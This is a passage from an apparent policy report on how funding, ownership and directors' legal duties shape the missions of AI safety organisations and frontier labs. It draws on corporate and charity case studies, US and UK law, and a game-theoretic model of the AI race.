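If half of independent studies favour a product, these figures imply that about 64% of sponsored studies would favour it. If bias explained the whole gap, it would have turned about 27% of unfavourable results favourable, which is close to the one in four chance assumed in the earlier example of a paid evaluator.

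Bias may not explain all of it. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, which would be another case of selection. The reviewers still concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks on a study's methods can't explain. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of those checks, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

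The pattern has persisted. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded entirely, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

If the usual checks don't catch the bias, it probably comes from earlier choices, such as which rival treatment to test against, or from leaving disappointing results unpublished. An AI evaluator could likewise test flawlessly for a danger that the lab already knew its model didn't pose. A rule on fees therefore does little unless the evaluator also chooses what to test. Since sponsored papers' conclusions are more favourable than their results, evaluators should publish their results in enough detail for readers to draw their own conclusions.

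### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker known for political campaigning, sold itself to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000. It obtained some of the strongest contractual protection that any company has kept after a sale. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing that the company's charitable foundation made jointly with its independent directors, describes the main terms:

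- An independent board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand.
- It could stop the chief executive from launching products, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.
- Its independent directors held a majority and chose their own successors.
- Unilever could not remove an independent director unless most of them asked it to in writing.

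Unilever's chief counsel at the time said the board would always be there: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

For about two decades, the arrangement mostly worked. The directors say they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. The foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years.

The relationship began to break down in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's said it would end its sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent. The directors sued, and in a December 2022 settlement Unilever promised to respect their authority. They sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and later alleged that it had also suppressed criticism of President Trump. They also say a Unilever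 executive told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, "You need to fix your board." Unilever denies censoring the company and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum. Within days Magnum introduced new rules on who could serve as an independent director of Ben & Jerry's, including a nine-year limit. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her seat at once, and the directors say the rules were designed to disqualify all of them. Magnum says the changes fit the merger agreement and standard corporate practice (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). It also accuses Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

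On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He reasoned that the agreement gave the board authority over parts of the business but no right to sue on the company's behalf, and accepted that these provisions were "in tension" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments in their own names, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

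Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). The foundation has lost its funding and its office. It will suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*).

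It is less clear whether Ben & Jerry's itself has drifted. It still campaigns on refugees and democracy, its sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026, and its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, says it can pursue its mission under Magnum (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*). Ben Cohen, a co-founder, doubts that it will keep taking stands "that not everybody agrees with". He has a point, since an owner has little reason to stop campaigns that don't hurt its business. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a safety team allowed to publish anything except findings that would delay the parent company's next product.

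Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers are asking whether the structure was ever built to last. It lasted about 21 years, longer than any frontier lab has existed. But the directors had powers they could not fully enforce, and their owner controlled the foundation's money and, for now, the rules on who could serve. A lab that negotiates a safety board into a sale should get that board an explicit right to sue, a legal budget the buyer can't cut, and a ban on changing the eligibility rules without the board's consent. These terms should also bind any later owner.

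### Mozilla

Mozilla, a nonprofit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox web browser, has long depended on money from a competitor. Google, which has made the rival browser Chrome since 2008, pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief told a US court that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

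Mozilla has nevertheless made choices that Google can't have liked. In 2014 it made Yahoo the default search engine in the United States for three years. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many of the cookies that advertising companies use to track people across the web, and Google is the largest of those companies.

The same court case also provides evidence on the other side. The US government wanted to stop Google from paying for default positions. Mozilla opposed the proposed ban and warned that losing the money could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla may well have been right that the ban would harm competition, but an organisation founded to keep the web open was defending its largest competitor's payments. In September 2025 the judge let the payments continue and barred exclusive deals.

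Mozilla seems to have stayed most independent in how it designed its product, and less so where Google's ability to pay was at stake. It could also afford to leave Google in 2014, because another search company wanted to take Google's place. A lab that buys compute from a competitor might similarly build what it likes but hesitate to support a rule that threatened its supply.

### Sweet Briar College

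A board can also give up too early. In March 2015 the board of Sweet Briar, a small women's college in Virginia, announced that the college would close that summer because the board saw no way to pay for its future. The college still had an endowment of about $85 million, although donors had restricted how it could spend much of that money.

Former students raised money and supported a legal challenge. In a settlement that June, they promised $12 million and Virginia's attorney general agreed to lift restrictions on $16 million of the endowment. The president and most of the board left, and the college was still teaching ten years later.

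The board had decided before it found out what its supporters would give. It had some reason for secrecy, since students and staff leave a college that says it may close. It was also right to act while there was enough money for an orderly closure. But it could have approached its largest donors privately, with a deadline, before it voted.

Sweet Briar is memorable partly because such rescues are unusual, and one success is not a reason for every failing organisation to carry on. The Center for AI Policy also appealed to the public but still closed.

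### Scale and speed

A rescue like Sweet Briar's would work for an AI charity but not for a frontier lab. The $12 million the college's supporters promised would cover nearly a year and a half of METR's spending at its 2025 rate, but only about three hours of Anthropic's at its rate in the first half of 2026. Anyone able to rescue a frontier lab is likely to be a technology company, a very large investor or a government, and would probably ask for something in return.

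Frontier labs also lack a good comparison group. Economists could compare hospitals that converted with thousands of similar ones that never did. Nearly every frontier lab depends on large investors or belongs to a large company, so if they all shortened their safety testing, it would be hard to tell how much was due to their partners and how much to competition between labs. A hospital can also stay the same size for decades and remain useful, while a lab that stops growing soon has outdated models.

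Drift matters more when technology changes quickly. The rise in deaths that Picone and colleagues found occurred within two years, which is long enough for a lab to release several generations of models. With annual reviews, reviewers might notice a problem only after the affected models were in use. Reviews tied to each major release would be more useful.

Courts are even slower. Ben & Jerry's directors waited 21 months after filing their second lawsuit to learn that most of their claims could not proceed. An ice-cream company can publish a delayed statement or restore an old recipe, but a lab can't recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. The lab's safety board would be better protected if each release required its approval, so that the buyer would have to go to court to release a model without it.

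## What does the law require of directors when money runs short?

Directors' duties depend on an organisation's legal form. A charity's directors must pursue its purpose, an ordinary company's directors must serve its shareholders, and a public benefit corporation's directors must balance the two. If the organisation becomes insolvent, its directors must also consider its creditors. It also matters who can enforce each duty, because the Ben & Jerry's case showed that a board's authority may have little effect if the board can't sue.

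### US charities

Directors of an American charity owe it duties of care, loyalty and obedience. Care requires them to inform themselves and act as diligently as a sensible person would in their position. Loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own, which usually involves disclosing conflicts of interest and not voting on the matters involved. Obedience requires them to follow the charity's stated purpose.

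A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors make a mistake, and many boards choose their own successors. The state attorney general therefore acts for the public. Donors usually can't sue, because the money stops being theirs once they donate it. This rule protects charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors, but it leaves enforcement to an office that oversees thousands of charities and may hear of a problem late. A donor who attaches written conditions to a gift, and reserves the right to enforce them, is in a stronger position to sue.

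If a charity closes or sells itself, its money must keep serving a similar purpose. Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013) gives the example of a soup kitchen that sells itself to a restaurant chain, where the attorney general would require all its assets to keep serving the homeless. A charity that tests AI models therefore couldn't sell itself to a lab and share the proceeds among its directors, and it would struggle to justify spending the money on disease research.

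### The hospital that tried to sell its building

Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a charity founded in 1869, treated patients and trained surgeons on a valuable site in New York. In January 1999 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre, made an unexpected offer for the site. That month the hospital's finance chief forecast a loss of $3.4 million to $6.4 million for the year. The board voted to sell about five weeks later.

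The board eventually agreed to sell to the cancer centre and a property developer for $41 million. It planned to close the hospital and spend the money on clinics in poorer neighbourhoods. New York law allowed the sale only if a court found that the terms were fair and reasonable and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes. Fried (1999) found in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* that the sale met neither condition and refused to approve it.

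The clinics might have done a lot of good, but the judge thought the board had made its decisions in the wrong order. Fried wrote that abandoning a charity's central mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort". The board should have studied whether the hospital could survive before it considered a new purpose. Instead it learned what the land was worth, decided to sell, and then looked for a use for the proceeds. It commissioned no study of the clinics until the state health department asked for a business plan.

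Two other hospital groups had offered to keep the hospital open:

- **Continuum Health Partners** offered to cover all losses for five years and invest up to $15 million. The existing directors would have had to resign, though some could have returned as a minority.
- **Lenox Hill** offered to invest at least $3 million a year for ten years. It would have put two of the buildings, worth $16.6 million to $20.2 million, into a foundation run by the existing directors.

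The board never seriously considered either offer. Its financial adviser didn't tell the directors that Continuum would cover the losses. The adviser would earn 1% of the value of a deal, about $410,000 on a $41 million sale, and two directors didn't know that the fee depended on a deal. The judge concluded that the board had confused preserving the hospital with preserving itself.

The board had also repaid $16.2 million of bonds early, taking $9.4 million from its cash reserves. One director feared that the lender could otherwise force the hospital into bankruptcy. But creditors can't force a charitable hospital into bankruptcy under US law, and nobody had asked what the lender would do. The judge took the repayment as evidence that the board was already preparing to sell.

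The attorney general's staff learned of the sale from the *New York Times*. By the time the case reached court, the hospital had already ended its training programme and asked the state for permission to close. If it had closed before the court ruled, a refusal to approve the sale would have come too late to save it. An AI charity could lose its staff even faster once they heard of a sale, so its directors should approach the attorney general before they announce anything.

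In *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp*, a charity's sale contract promised the developer up to $800,000 in expenses if the court refused permission for the sale. New York's highest court held that a judge who refuses such a sale must also decide whether a promise like this is fair and serves the charity's purpose. A partner that negotiates a break fee with a charity may therefore never collect it.

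The ruling applied a New York statute, and the hospital had two rescue offers. A board without such offers would find it easier to justify a new purpose. But a charity whose name and staff are worth more to a lab than its reports earn could easily make the same mistake. Its directors would need evidence that the charity couldn't continue, and a record of looking for a partner that would preserve its work.

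### What the court decided in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk got further than most donors when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let his claim against OpenAI go to trial in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she found the evidence unclear. But Musk said that his gifts had a specific charitable purpose and two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

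On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. That finding defeated his main claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (the defendants unfairly keeping gains). It also defeated his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

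Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains the dispute over timing. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, and he sued in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he sued too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

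The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's account to be "just that: stories". That overstates the result, since the jurors stopped at the first question on their form. Musk also overstated the result when he said the only question was when OpenAI's leaders had stolen a charity, because no court has found that they did.

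Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he may struggle because the deadline depended on a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. The judge said substantial evidence supported this one. Musk's antitrust claims could still lead to a second phase of the case, although Swift (2026) observes in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition won't help him.

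Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone who wants to challenge mission drift. A donor may not have enough evidence to sue until the change is obvious, and by then it may be too late. Requiring regular reports in the grant agreement would help, as would a clause that treats each later breach as a new one.

### Trustees in England and Wales

The Charity Commission's guidance tells trustees to act early. They should keep their cash-flow forecasts current, find out what is causing the shortfall, take professional advice and record the reasons for their decisions. They can cut costs, ask funders for help, share services or merge. They shouldn't take on debts the charity can't realistically pay.

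Trustees must also keep restricted funds, which donors gave for a particular purpose, separate from general funds. If a research charity has £2 million in the bank but £1.5 million of it is restricted to one project, only £500,000 is available for general costs such as rent and general salaries. At £100,000 a month, that lasts five months rather than 20. The trustees could ask the donor to lift the restriction, but they can't simply spend the money on something else.

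Trustees of a charitable company are not normally liable for its debts. But a court can make them contribute if they kept the charity running after they should have realised that it could not avoid insolvent liquidation, unless they then did everything they should have to limit creditors' losses. Trustees of an unincorporated charity may have to pay its debts themselves.

Courts don't treat every financial collapse as misconduct. Kids Company, a London children's charity with almost no reserves, collapsed in 2015. The Official Receiver, who investigates failed companies, asked the High Court to ban its former trustees and chief executive from running companies, but the court refused in 2021. A year later, the Charity Commission did find mismanagement, because the charity had repeatedly paid its workers, the tax authority and other creditors late.

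### How much discretion does a public benefit corporation's board have?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision.

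Directors have a great deal of freedom. A lab's board could refuse a $5 billion investment because the investor wanted shorter safety tests, while another could accept the same terms because it thought the money would do more good than the longer tests. Both decisions could be lawful. OpenAI's directors have less discretion on safety, where the company's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general require them to consider only the mission.

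Only shareholders can sue directors over their duty to balance competing interests. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Amazon and Google own far more than this, so they appear able to sue even though they have almost no votes. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model can't sue under this duty, because directors don't owe it to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

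A safety charity with $2 million could buy enough shares to bring a case, though it would normally have to own them before the decision it wanted to challenge. The court would judge the directors by a very forgiving standard. Unless they had a conflict of interest, misjudging the balance wouldn't by default count as disloyalty, so a shareholder would have little chance of winning damages from them.

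Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. OpenAI's board sometimes made decisions without first hearing about the dangers. The requirement would make directors more likely to hear about them in time, but it wouldn't specify how much profit to give up.

Public benefit corporations differ most clearly from ordinary companies in a takeover. Suppose a rival offers $10 billion in cash for a lab and plans to disband its safety team, while another buyer offers $8 billion and would keep it. The 1986 Delaware case Revlon requires an ordinary company's directors to seek the best price reasonably available once they decide to sell control for cash. They would probably have to take the $10 billion unless that offer was less certain to go through. A public benefit corporation's directors could recommend the $8 billion offer, although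 Delaware's courts have hardly tested this freedom.

Ordinary companies don't have to accept every high bid. In 2011 a Delaware judge let the board of Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, block an offer of $70 a share that the board thought too low. Another firm agreed to pay $143 a share in 2015. But directors need a reason connected to shareholders' returns. The founders of craigslist, the classified advertising site, defended a measure against eBay as protection for the site's community culture. In 2010 a judge ruled that this wasn't a valid purpose for a for-profit company's board.

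Shareholders can also end a company's status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020 this has required board approval and a simple majority of the voting shares, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Before then it required two thirds. A safety-focused lab should put a higher threshold in its charter while its founders still control the vote.

### When the company becomes insolvent

Shareholders own what is left after a company pays its debts. If the company owes more than it owns, further losses fall mainly on creditors, while shareholders with nothing left to lose may favour a gamble. Courts therefore let creditors challenge some of the directors' actions.

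In the main Delaware case, Gheewalla (2007), the creditor was a charity that held radio spectrum licences. Clearwire, a telecoms company, had agreed to pay to use them but then ran out of money. The charity sued Clearwire directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, the company's main backer, and accused them of serving the bank's interests. Delaware's Supreme Court held that creditors can't sue directors directly for breaching their duties, even if the company is insolvent. They can sue on an insolvent company's behalf, but any money they recover goes to the company. If the company is close to insolvency but still solvent, directors must keep serving it and its shareholders.

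In Quadrant (2015), a lower Delaware court decided that a creditor need only show that the company was insolvent when the creditor sued, not that it was beyond rescue or stayed insolvent throughout the case. The court also said that directors don't have to close an insolvent company and can keep it going if they honestly believe it may recover, even if creditors end up with less.

Courts are stricter about payments to a controlling shareholder. The creditor in Quadrant complained that the company had paid its owner excessive fees, along with interest it could have deferred. An insolvent lab should be especially careful about paying a partner that controls it and sells it compute. If the partner doesn't control the lab, a court would probably give the directors more freedom to choose which bills to pay.

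Creditors rely mostly on their contracts. They can demand payment, seize assets that secure a loan, or ask a court to put a company into bankruptcy. They or a bankruptcy trustee can also undo transfers that an insolvent company made for much less than fair value. If a lab gave its research tools to a friendly charity just before failing, a court might take them back.

English law requires directors to consider creditors' interests slightly earlier. The UK Supreme Court held in 2022 that this duty arises once a company is insolvent or on the brink of insolvency, or once insolvent liquidation is probable. The rule also covers charities that are companies.

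### May directors choose closure, or a rescue that dilutes the purpose?

| Legal form | Closure instead of a lucrative rescue | A rescue that dilutes the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US charity | Yes, after a serious search for a rescue that keeps the purpose | Only as a last resort, and often only if the attorney general or a court agrees |
| Charity in England and Wales | Yes, if closure is the best way to serve its purposes | Only if the new purposes are charitable, and generally with the Charity Commission's consent |
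| Ordinary Delaware company | Hard to justify if shareholders would get more from the rescue | Yes, since a purpose other than profit has little legal force |
| Public benefit corporation | Yes, if directors can justify the balance and shareholders approve | Yes, if directors are informed and have no conflict of interest |
| Insolvent Delaware company | Yes, but creditors may object if the rescue would have repaid more | Yes, and creditors may press for it |

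In 2023, Helen Toner said that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That was a legally sound position for a charity's director, but the directors of an ordinary company could not have relied on it.

The board of a solvent company usually can't close it alone, because holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve. Whatever remains after the debts are paid goes to shareholders, so closing early mainly repays investors, whereas a charity could use its remaining assets to fund a successor. A lab that wants its safety research to continue after it closes should arrange that in its charter or in a contract with a charity, well before it is short of money.

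The directors of a solvent AI lab organised as a public benefit corporation could reasonably decide to delete a dangerous model or refuse to sell it. Once the lab is insolvent, the model may be its most valuable asset. Creditors could argue that deleting it destroyed their best chance of repayment, and a bankruptcy trustee would be under pressure to sell it to the highest bidder. No court has settled how to weigh a public benefit purpose against that claim. The board could reduce the risk by getting its lenders to agree, when they make the loan, that the lab may destroy a model that fails a specified safety test.

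## Does keeping a safety-focused lab in business make AI safer?

Directors who can legally close a lab still have to decide whether they should, which depends on how much good the lab does by surviving. Even an expensive rescue may be worthwhile if a careful lab makes AI safer by staying among the leaders. But if the lab mainly adds another competitor, rescuing it could do harm even if the rescue is cheap.

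The doubt applies mostly to frontier labs. An evaluator such as METR doesn't build stronger models, so keeping it in business does little to speed up the race to build them.

### The case for staying at the frontier

People who want a careful lab to survive usually argue in four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one lab builds it, because several companies in more than one country can.
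2. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers train, test and release it.
3. A careful lab with leading models can do better safety research, set standards that rivals copy, and give governments advice they take seriously.
4. Leading models cost billions of dollars, so the lab needs revenue and investors, and sometimes a large partner.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives one of the fullest arguments that a safety-focused lab can make AI safer. Anthropic's founders thought that a company that built AI carefully could lower the risk from everyone's models, through what he calls a Race to the Top. Other companies would adopt its published safety methods and copy its responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he says a Race to the Top doesn't mean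 rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The first step is partly self-fulfilling. If every lab continues because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei in effect commits to racing by declaring that others will go ahead regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not even serve the racer's own interests.

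The third step doesn't specify how close to the front a lab must be. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. A month later he added that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't the leader. A board should find out how much less powerfully, because a lab that can do most of its good from third place needs much less money than one that has to be first.

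### The case against

A strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly.

The need for revenue can also distort a lab's judgement. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. A lab that believes it must stay at the frontier can justify taking money from almost any source, as Amodei did for Gulf investment in his memo.

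A careful lab may also make AI development look more respectable than it is. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. That supports his claim that good practices attract talent, but some of those recruits now build more powerful models and might not have worked for a lab they thought reckless. Investors and officials may also feel reassured that people who worry about AI are building it.

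### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

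A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level and one of them cuts its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and would now win with a more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

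s = μ / (en), or full safety if μ is at least en.

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams, the chance rises to 67%, and with five, to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance with three teams is 33%, and two teams take every precaution.

More information makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With two teams and the same values of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Amodei says leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which is the dangerous case in this model.

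Adding teams can lower the risk, but only when skill matters far more than cutting corners on safety. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

### What if one team is more careful?

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same motives, so their results don't directly apply to a lab that is more careful than its rivals. But their equations allow a rough test. In the table, μ and e stay at 1, nobody knows the random part of any team's capability, and one added lab always takes full precautions. That lab's head start is extra capability, measured on a scale where the random part ranges from 0 to 1.

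| Teams in the race | Safety the ordinary labs choose | Chance the careful lab wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary labs | 50% | n/a | 50% |
| Three ordinary labs | 33% | n/a | 67% |
| Two ordinary labs and a careful one | 48% | 4% | 50% |
| The same, with a head start of 0.5 | 38% | 23% | 47% |
| The same, with a head start of 1 | 28% | 60% | 29% |

A careful lab with no head start almost never wins the race, and the risk of disaster stays about the same. A careful lab with a large head start reduces the risk substantially, even though its rivals respond by taking far fewer precautions. But if a lab with no head start lowers its safety to 75% to keep up, the chance of disaster rises to 52%, slightly higher than if the lab didn't exist.

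These numbers depend on very simple assumptions, and a lower e would make the rivals safer. Still, the numbers suggest that a careful lab can't do much good by winning unless it is well ahead. Its value would have to come mostly from changing what other labs do, which is also what Amodei claims.

In the model, teams can't copy one another's safety methods, learn from accidents or respond to a regulator. A reader raised this omission with Armstrong in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*. The model also leaves out money, has a single finish line and assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes the last two assumptions by modelling many rounds of development, in which careless teams move faster but bear the risk themselves.

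Two recent models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would slow competitors down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however terrible the outcome would be, because they would suffer it whoever moved first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed and can pause at any time. They race when the danger is low, but greater danger, faster progress on safety and more patience all favour restraint. The second model seems closer to how labs behave now, since they release AI models every few months and can react to one another.

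The models also give conflicting results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals increases risk. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a two-firm model like the one just described, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Openness may therefore be dangerous while labs are racing but necessary once they try to stop. Benton wants more openness to help restrain AI companies, because he doubts that politicians will do so while outsiders can't see what the companies have built.

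A lab short of money might also become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people playing a simplified race and linked unsafe choices to falling behind. Playing a game differs from running a company, but the result suggests that a rescue could encourage unsafe choices if it keeps a lab in the race but well behind.

### Have rivals copied good practices?

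Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since labs compete fiercely for researchers, but he is describing his own company's success and doesn't name the practices or the rivals.

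Safety frameworks are one case where outsiders can check a safety-focused lab's influence on its rivals. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks in December 2023 and May 2024. Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit, but METR had helped to develop the idea and governments were pressing companies for such policies at the time, so rivals might have written them anyway. Anthropic later weakened its policy because competitors were racing ahead, which shows that rivals can also influence a safety-focused lab.

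Embedded evaluators may be a newer example. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But the attack on Hugging Face that summer had given the government its own strong reason to want more oversight, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example mattered.

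Rivals haven't copied all of Anthropic's practices. OpenAI and Google signed Pentagon deals after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Amodei says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Labs seem more willing to copy practices that help them recruit than ones that lose them customers.

### Have careful labs hurried their rivals?

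Safety-focused labs have added competitors to the AI race. OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic as a rival to OpenAI, so three of the strongest competitors began with people who worried about the race.

The clearest case of one lab hurrying another is Google's reaction to ChatGPT. Anthropic had a working version of Claude earlier in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. This didn't prevent the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It is harder to show that Claude prompted a particular rival's release, though Anthropic is now strong enough that its competitors must respond to it.

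Anthropic has also held back its own models. It had its Mythos models in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber defenders use them until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei believes Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay gave defenders a useful few months, but one company acting cautiously couldn't keep the ability rare for long.

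In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how well a model's aims match those its developers intend). The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve the next ones. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two he thinks alignment research needs.

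### Where would the staff and chips go?

Closing a frontier lab wouldn't remove its people from the field. If Anthropic closed, rivals would probably compete for its researchers within days, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's in 2023. Cloud suppliers could also rent those rivals the chips Anthropic had used. If the remaining labs took on all the researchers and chips, there would be one fewer competitor but nearly as much work on stronger models.

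Keeping a safety-focused lab in business does less to speed up AI if its engineers would otherwise do similar work elsewhere. It also does less for safety if its safety researchers would continue their work elsewhere, and the methods the lab has already published would remain available if it closed.

Some of the value could still disappear. A safety team may have little influence under managers who don't want one, and a researcher who moves to a charity loses everyday access to the strongest unreleased models. That access matters more than it used to. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight".

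*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. On that view, closing or merging a lab could help even if all its people and chips stayed in the industry, because fewer firms would be competing. But if the careful lab is the one that disappears, the remaining firms might put less into safety than it did.

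### The dispute about leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement quoted in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

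Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He argued that rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

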